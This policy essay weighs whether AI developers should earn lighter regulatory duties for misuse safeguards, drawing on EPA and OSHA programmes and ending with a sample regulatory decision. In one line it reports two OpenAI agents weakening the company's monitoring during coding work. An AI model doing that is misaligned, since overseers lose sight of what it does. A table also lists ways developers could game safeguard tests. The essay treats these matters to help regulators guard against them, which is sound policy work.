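- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability for some errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. PYMNTS reports that developers would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's training, testing and limits.
- Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, Fathom reports.
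- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in committee in September 2026.

None of these measures would lower a model's designation. California came closest to offering a large reward for certification, but legislators removed it after critics warned that certified companies would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers.

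### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer's full duties cost it 10 units a year, and credit for safeguards cuts that by 6. Strong safeguards cost 4, while a sham safeguard, which passes the regulator's test but wouldn't stop a real attacker, costs 1.

| Developer's choice | Cost of safeguards | Cost of duties | Total before penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong safeguards, no credit on offer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
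| Strong safeguards with credit | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Sham with credit | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If safeguards earn lighter duties, strong safeguards cost a developer less than having none, which is the incentive argument for giving credit. But sham safeguards cost 3 less than strong ones, so being honest costs the developer less only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 3.

If the regulator's only penalty is to take back the year's credit, worth 6, it has to catch more than half of all shams to deter them. With a penalty of 30, it needs to catch just over 10%. But very large penalties can also deter honest developers, because the regulator may wrongly punish one whose classifier fails against a new jailbreak. If that happens 7% of the time and the penalty is 30, the honest developer's expected cost rises from 8 to 10.1, and the developer does better not to apply.

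If a cautious regulator starts with a small credit, it could attract the wrong applicants. If the credit cuts the cost of duties by only 3, from 10 to 7, a developer that adopts strong safeguards pays 4 for the safeguards and 7 for the duties. That total of 11 is more than the 10 it pays without them. A developer that adopts sham safeguards pays 1 + 7 = 8. Unless the expected penalty for a sham is above 2, the applicants will be developers with sham safeguards and those that already had strong ones.

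Developers that would have adopted a safeguard anyway get a windfall. If a company already needs a good classifier to keep its business customers, giving it credit for the classifier lightens its duties without changing what it does. The public gains nothing and loses whatever protection the waived duties provided. The case for credit is therefore strongest where a developer wouldn't otherwise pay for the safeguard and the waived duty is redundant.

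### How gaming would look

AI regulators have given developers little reward for passing safeguard tests, so there is almost no direct record of gaming. The likely ways to game the tests are easy to predict, and most would leave traces that an official could look for.

| Method | Example | How it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning to a known test | The classifier learns to recognise the regulator's questions | It does much worse on new questions |
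| Testing a different version | Only the tested model has extra safety instructions | Inspectors using ordinary accounts get different answers |
| Choosing a friendly assessor | The developer hires a firm known to be lenient | One firm passes far more systems than others, or developers change firms after failing |
| Defining misuse narrowly | The test counts only requests that name a listed pathogen | Experts get dangerous help with requests that the test leaves out |
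| Over-blocking during review | The classifier refuses most biology questions until the test is over | Refusals of harmless requests fall sharply after approval |

Tuning is the easiest of these to catch. A classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous requests should miss about two of 200 new ones. If it misses 40, the developer has probably fitted it to the old requests. The regulator has to keep the new requests secret and replace them after each use, which means paying experts to write them.

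A fall in refusals after approval is ambiguous, as it was when Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests. An official would have to repeat the test attacks to tell whether the safeguards had weakened.

Lenient assessors may be the hardest problem, because the developer usually chooses and pays them. The Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. Under California's final law, an official verifier may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

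The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would revoke a verifier's licence if developers it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer hadn't made the recommended fix. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems. They would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the government could order another assessment to check the findings. But the developer would still choose its verifier. Having the regulator assign verifiers would remove the incentive to look for a lenient one.

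The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in the law because verifiers can adapt as models change. That should also make it harder for developers to tune their models to a test, since the test would keep changing.

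Refusing to give any credit for safeguards wouldn't end gaming, because developers can also game a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that rules can count training compute in many ways, which gives companies a reason to keep their models just below the threshold. Suppose a main training run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating artificial training text takes another 2 × 10²⁵. The model is above California's threshold only if the second figure counts.

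Triggers based on dangerous abilities create a different incentive. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer may not look very hard for such an ability if finding one would bring heavier duties. That would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers. Requiring outside testing reduces the problem, but outsiders need the developer's help to test a model well.

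### Two programmes that rewarded good conduct

American regulators have tried giving lighter oversight to companies with good records. To join EPA's Performance Track programme, a site needed a system for managing its environmental effects, a record of complying with the law, contact with its community, and public commitments to improvements that no law required. EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections. Some could also report less often on air pollution and store hazardous waste for longer. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, count 783 members over the programme's life.

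EPA's Inspector General found that only two of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments. Members could still have met about half of what they promised, since a site with four commitments and an independent 50% chance of meeting each would meet all four only about 6% of the time. Most members also had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their industry's average, but some had worse records, and EPA was presenting every member as an environmental leader.

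Coglianese and Nash compared members with similar sites outside the programme, using five matched pairs and a large survey. They found little evidence that members performed better. This fits with the Inspector General's findings, since a site can beat its industry's average without beating a similar site that never applied. The clearest difference was that members cared more about government recognition and did more outreach, which suggests that EPA was partly rewarding companies for good public relations.

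EPA had about 18 staff running the programme at headquarters and the equivalent of 15 in its regional offices, or roughly one for every 17 of the 547 members it had at the end. It isn't clear that running the programme took less work than the inspections it replaced.

Lisa Jackson called Performance Track "window-dressing" shortly before President Obama nominated her to run EPA, and she ended it in 2009. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* is more favorable, describing mixed success and encouraging EPA to keep looking for approaches that supplement ordinary regulation.

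EPA had modelled the programme on the much longer-lasting Voluntary Protection Programs, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, has run since 1982. Sites with strong safety systems and low injury rates are exempt from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects them after deaths, serious injuries or complaints, and it re-evaluates top-rated sites every three to five years. Volunteers from other member sites help with some of the reviews, which gives them an obvious opportunity to be lenient towards fellow members.

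GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, examined the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's programme files contained no record of what its staff had done in response. Some sites had committed safety violations related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations, and some that no longer qualified stayed in the programme. During roughly the same period, OSHA doubled the number of members to more than 2,000.

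Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found problems at 236 of 1,834 participants, or 13%. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average, and inspectors had cited the other 79 for violations. Most kept their status, and a site with high injury rates could stay in the programme for up to six years. The auditors also checked 63 site reviews. In 38 of them, the injury rates differed by more than 50% from figures based on the employers' own reports. The auditors didn't choose those reviews at random, so the problem may be less common across the programme.

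OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure of safety and that the vast majority of members had exemplary systems. The second claim may well be true, since 87% of participants raised neither concern. But GAO found that OSHA had never assessed whether the programme reduced injuries, so OSHA couldn't show what the public got in return for fewer inspections.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) still include nearly 1,900 workplaces, according to BIC Magazine. OSHA updated the requirements in June 2026 (Occupational Health & Safety, *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2026). J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) describes a new "Elite" level for sites that have held the top rating for at least 15 years. A bill to write the programme into law reached the full House in March (BillSponsor, *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025*,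 2025).

Both agencies rewarded sites with fewer inspections, and so learned less about the sites they trusted most. That should worry an AI regulator, even though neither record proves that lighter oversight made sites dirtier or more dangerous. In the earlier calculation, if credit cuts the chance of catching a sham from 20% to 5%, the penalty needed to deter one rises from 15 to 60.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than a pollution regulator does. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American developers at the frontier at five to ten, so officials could examine each one closely. But AI safeguards, unlike a factory's pollution controls, face people who are trying to defeat them, and a sham classifier could allow a great deal of damage before the next review.

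### Rewards that leave the duties in place

A regulator or legislature can reward good safeguards without removing any duties. Negligence law already does this to some extent, because a company that took reasonable care has a better defence in court. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $5 million a year and could reduce that to $3 million by spending $1 million on better monitoring. It then has a good reason to pay for the monitoring. If certification made it immune from those lawsuits, the monitoring would no longer save it any money.

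California's final law keeps that incentive, because a court can weigh an audit against the other evidence. But liability is a limited reward, because courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

Governments can also favour well-guarded models when they buy AI services. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of government buyers, businesses and consumers might be enough reward for certification. If a safeguard proved to be a sham, a government could stop buying the product, and the developer would still have been reporting incidents and protecting its weights all along. Government purchasing has little influence on a developer with few government customers.

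Faster review is probably the safest reward a regulator can offer. Performance Track offered members quicker renewal of some water-pollution permits. An AI regulator could put developers with good records at the front of the queue for the same tests that everyone else takes. The regulator would still learn just as much about each model, and it could immediately send any developer it caught cheating to the back of the queue. But faster review is valuable only where developers have to wait for approval, and neither the EU nor California generally makes them wait.

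If a regulator waives a duty, it should choose one that doesn't help detect sham safeguards. The requirement for a second layer of filtering is a better candidate than outside tests or incident reports.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than models, which would avoid much of the argument over designation. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. Officials would then not have to decide how to count a model's compute or whether an updated model is a new one.

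A company-based law also suits risks that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of training methods or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if internal processes fail. A developer would report regularly on new abilities and precautions across all its models, and also before any major decision that could sharply increase the risk.

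Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a high threshold would miss the smaller companies that make those models. They admit that they have no very good answer to this.

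The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those that have over $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, this spares smaller innovators. But the published safety framework has to cover only models above the compute threshold. A rich company's strongest model could fall outside the framework if the company trained it efficiently, as Anthropic has done with some of its own models. A trigger based on spending alone would close that gap.

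Under company-based regulation, two developers that each spend $2 billion a year would have the same duties even if one guarded its models far better. This leaves open whether to reward safeguards, but any reward could be fairer because the regulator could consider the company's security and internal use as well as its public classifier. The FRONTIER Act allows a modest reward of this kind. Verifiers would decide how often to report on a developer based on the risks it poses, so a careful company might face fewer reports, but always at least one every six months.

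## How to keep safeguards in place after a lighter designation

Suppose the developer in the example gets lighter duties for its public release because its misuse classifier has passed every test. A year later the classifier may be much weaker, even if nobody at the company meant to cheat.

### How safeguards weaken without bad faith

Customers complain about wrongly blocked requests, so the product team loosens the classifier. Engineers connect the model to new tools or let customers fine-tune it, and the old tests no longer cover everything it can do. The sales team admits more partners to the version with fewer restrictions. Managers looking for savings notice what monitoring costs. A rival wins customers with a model that refuses fewer requests. When the company has a better model to sell, it may publish the old model's weights.

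A series of small changes can greatly weaken a safeguard, even if no single change would look alarming. For example, if a classifier lets 1% of attacks through and the company loosens it eight times in two years, by half a percentage point each time, the classifier will then let 5% through, five times as many as before.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly have ordinary explanations:

- In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders, because it considered jailbreaks the likelier threat.
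- In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions. He said they had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users, and that OpenAI now had new tools for the serious cases.
- In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions.
- In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during routine coding work, without any employee deciding to.

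Only the ChatGPT and Fable 5 changes loosened safeguards that already applied to the public. Neither company had a lighter designation to lose, and there is no public evidence that any of the four changes caused serious harm. But a regulator that had counted the earlier safeguards toward a lighter designation would have needed to know about all four in advance, and even OpenAI didn't know what its agents were about to do.

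### Counting only enforceable controls

American air-pollution law is the closest parallel, because it lets a plant qualify for a lighter class by using pollution-control equipment that the owner could turn down. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it has the potential to emit at least 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant, such as benzene, or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources must meet strict standards based on the best-controlled plants in their industry. Every other plant is an "area source", which usually faces looser standards.

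EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) defines a plant's potential to emit as the most it could release under its physical and operational design. Under this definition, pollution controls and limits on operating hours count as part of that design only if they are enforceable.

Suppose a furniture factory running nonstop would release 60 tons of a solvent a year without controls, but its incinerator destroys 95% of the vapour, leaving 3 tons. If the factory's permit requires the incinerator, regulators count the factory's potential to emit as 3 tons and classify it as an area source. If the owner runs the incinerator voluntarily, regulators count 60 tons and classify the factory as a major source, even though it still emits 3 tons.

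EPA does not let operators count a scrubber when they calculate a worst-case chemical accident, but it counts an enforceable one under this law. The difference makes sense because this law concerns total emissions over a year, and a week without the incinerator would add only about 1.1 tons. A week without a misuse classifier might do no harm, or someone might get help with a weapon that week, so enforceability alone is a weaker reason to count a classifier than to count an emissions control.

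### "Once in, always in"

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* explains that complying with the strict standards often brings a major source's emissions below the threshold. A plant could therefore leave the strict class by following its rules, and would then no longer have to follow them. This is another form of the circularity argument. EPA barred such exits in 1995 and later allowed them again.

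| Date | Change | When a plant could leave the strict class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1995 | EPA adopts "once in, always in" | Only before its first deadline for meeting the strict standard |
| January 2018 | EPA withdraws the policy | At any time, with an enforceable limit on emissions |
| November 2020 | EPA writes the withdrawal into its regulations | At any time |
| September 2024 | EPA adds an exception | At any time, but plants under certain standards for seven long-lasting pollutants must keep meeting them |
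| June 2025 | Congress's repeal of the exception becomes law | At any time |

Without "once in, always in", the furniture factory could accept a permit limit of 9.9 tons and turn its incinerator down until it destroyed only 83.5% of the vapour. The factory's emissions would more than triple, but it would still be an area source.

As a remedy, EPA proposed in 2023 that a plant could leave the strict class only if it kept its existing controls or adopted others that officials had approved as keeping emissions within the old standard. EPA was still studying the comments when it issued a narrower rule in 2024, and it did not finalize this requirement.

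In the Congressional Record (2025), a House supporter of repeal complained that "once in, always in" kept a plant in the strict class even if it had invested heavily. The complaint is fair about incentives but overstates the 2024 rule, which applied only to plants under certain standards. Congress cancelled that rule in *Public Law 119-20* (2025), and ALL4's *Recent Congressional Review Act (CRA) Activity* (2025) notes that an agency can't then issue one that is "substantially the same". EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) restores the 2020 text and estimates savings of $65.5 million a year. Lawsuits against the 2020 rule were still pending in February 2026.

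### Whether emissions rose

Forecasts of the effect differed widely. Legal Planet's *Trump Administration's Quiet Policy Change Could More Than Double Toxic Air Pollution* (2018) covers California and explicitly assumes the worst case. The EPA's *Documentation of the illustrative emissions analysis* (Conner, 2020) projected a possible national increase in emissions of 919 to 1,258 tons a year, with about 3% of the plants it assessed emitting more. In one scenario, some plants near the threshold would cut their emissions by about 183 tons in total, which is the effect supporters of credit hope for.

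EPA also looked at what plants had done. *Review of Reclassification Actions* (Torres, 2020) examined permits for 69 plants that had left the strict class since January 2018 or were leaving it. Most still had to use the controls or low-pollution materials they had used before, and Conner mentions only one that might emit more. EPA accepted that many permits should have left a wider margin below the limit, and that some should have been clearer about how the plant would prove compliance.

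This is mildly reassuring, but the review covered permits, not emissions. Torres used national emissions data from 2017, before any of these plants could have left under the new policy. The sample also leans towards plants with little to gain from backsliding. Forty-five of the 69 apply paints and other coatings, and most of those in the first group EPA studied had switched to cleaner materials, which would be expensive to reverse. A misuse classifier is more like the incinerator, because its owner can turn it down in an afternoon and save money.

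Nobody seems to know whether emissions rose. Conner found no database that tracks plants' status and limits. Earthjustice, Environmental Defense Fund and others (2023), who oppose the policy, point out that EPA had found plants that changed class without filing the required notice. An AI regulator should therefore measure safeguards and misuse before it grants any credit, so that it has a baseline for later results.

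### What conditions a regulator could set

The factory's 9.9-ton permit shows the problem with only requiring a developer to stay below a limit. In the earlier scoring example, the harm from a model that scored 10 could double before the model reached the limit of 20. The regulator should instead require the developer to maintain the performance that earned the credit.

| Condition | Main cost | How it can fail |
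| --- | --- | --- |
| Named safeguards with a minimum performance | Experts have to keep writing new attacks | The developer meets the number while attackers use methods outside the test |
| Notice before changes | Slower product updates | Many small changes each fall below the level that requires notice |
| Repeat testing | Testers' fees and the developer's staff time | Safeguards weaken between tests |
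| Incident triggers | Time spent on minor reports | The developer looks less hard for incidents or reports them late |
| Expiry date | A new application each time | Officials renew without new evidence |
| Automatic return to full duties | The developer has to stay ready to resume them | It happens after the harm, or officials avoid it because it seems too harsh |
| Penalties | Legal disputes, and honest developers may not apply | The fine is smaller than the savings from weaker safeguards |

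When a regulator sets a minimum performance for safeguards, the test's pass mark must be stricter than that minimum, because a weak classifier can pass by chance. Suppose the regulator wants no more than 1% of attacks to succeed and tests each classifier with 1,000 independent attacks. If the pass mark is four or fewer successful attacks, a classifier with a true rate of 1% passes only about 3% of the time, but a good classifier with a true rate of 0.3% fails about 18% of the time. Running more attacks makes it less likely that a good classifier fails by chance. With 5,000 attacks and a pass mark of 37, the first classifier still passes about 3% of the time and the second almost never fails.

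Developers must notify the regulator before they change a safeguard. The EPA lets plants give notice up to 15 days after a change, which is too slow for a classifier that protects millions of conversations a day. The EU's requirement to notify again when the facts are about to change is a better model. To catch gradual loosening, the regulator should compare each new version with the one it originally tested, rather than with the previous version. Developers should still be free to tighten safeguards immediately, because waiting for permission would delay repairs.

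How often to test depends on how much harm a gap in safeguards would allow. Suppose a rollback of safeguards at a random moment raises the expected harm from 10 units a year to 40. With a test every three months, the weaker safeguards stay in place for an average of a month and a half before the next test and add 3.75 units of harm. Monthly tests cut the added harm to 1.25 units but triple the cost of testing. Sending a few planted attacks through ordinary accounts every day is a cheap supplement. It would quickly expose a classifier that someone had switched off, though not one that had become slightly weaker.

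Incident triggers depend on honest reporting. In October 2026, a federal task force told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If a developer loses its lighter duties every time it reports an incident, it has a reason to find fewer incidents. The regulator should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the incident, and let a developer keep its credit if it reports and repairs a fault on time.

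If a lighter designation has an expiry date, the developer has to prove its case again to keep it, and full duties return if officials do nothing. The date should be early because developers replace models quickly (Fable 5.1 lasted about ten weeks).

Air-pollution law already returns plants to stricter rules automatically. A plant that becomes a major source again must meet the strict standards immediately, according to Trihydro's *EPA Finalizes Changes to “Once In, Always In” Rule* (2020). An AI developer can resume filing reports within days, but it might need weeks to build a second filter that the regulator had waived. The regulator can require the developer to keep that filter ready, which uses up much of the saving, or to restrict the riskiest requests until the filter works.

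### When restoring the duties comes too late

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these conditions can get them back, and restoring the developer's full duties doesn't protect anyone from the copies. A large fine may at least deter other developers from doing the same.

The regulator should therefore require separate approval before publication, with enough time for a worst-case test. This requirement would delay an open-weight developer by some months. It also fails if the company ignores it or sells the model to someone it doesn't cover, so the conditions should bind any buyer.

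### Who would check

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

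The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, though President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

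The Accord does not specify who may audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter entry rules, but the Accord does leave this gap. An audit firm could help design a classifier, agree to examine only the parts that work, and then issue a favourable report.

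The auditors will also report to the company's board committee, and the Accord does not require them to tell a regulator anything. Before relying on them, a regulator would need to approve each auditor, see the report at the same time as the developer, and know what the auditor left out. The regulator should also exclude any firm that helped build the safeguards.

Auditors can do only part of the checking. They can use the records to check whether the classifier screened every request, who changed its settings and whether the developer gave notice. Testing whether the classifier stops attackers requires red-teamers. Desai likewise distinguishes evaluators who understand attacks from professionals who examine controls and evidence. The regulator should choose the red-teamers itself, because their results determine whether the developer keeps its lighter duties.

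### A sample decision

The decision below is for the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offered through a public interface. It assumes the regulator can vary individual duties based on a model's safeguards, a power that current EU and Californian rules don't clearly grant. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The model stays in the frontier class. In tests without safeguards, it gave novices significant help with biological weapons.
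2. This decision covers version 1.0 on the developer's public interface. It does not cover versions with fewer safeguards, new tools, customer fine-tuning or downloadable weights.
3. In tests of the guarded model, 14 of 5,000 attacks on biological topics succeeded. The developer therefore does not have to run a second filter on biology requests, and may commission three outside studies of biological misuse a year instead of four.
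4. All other duties remain, including those on cyberattacks, security for the weights, internal use, tests without safeguards and incident reports.
5. The misuse classifier must screen every request and answer. In each new test, no more than 37 of 5,000 attacks may succeed, and the classifier may refuse no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests.
6. The developer must give 30 days' notice of any change that could make the safeguards weaker than the version in clause 3. It may strengthen them at once if it tells the regulator within two days.
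7. Red-teamers chosen by the regulator will repeat the test every three months and before any change under clause 6 takes effect. They will use ordinary accounts and attacks that the developer has not seen. An approved auditor will check the classifier's records.
8. The developer must report any universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 24 hours and repair it within seven days. Until then, it must block advanced biology requests.
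9. The lighter duties end after six months, when the developer replaces the model, or when it breaks a condition, whichever comes first. Full duties then return without a new decision. The developer must block advanced biology requests until the second filter is running.
10. The developer may not publish or transfer the weights without separate approval. It must apply at least 90 days ahead and include the results of a worst-case test.
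11. If the developer conceals a change or an incident, it must pay at least ten times what it saved under clause 3 and may not apply again for two years.
12. The regulator will publish this decision and its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker.
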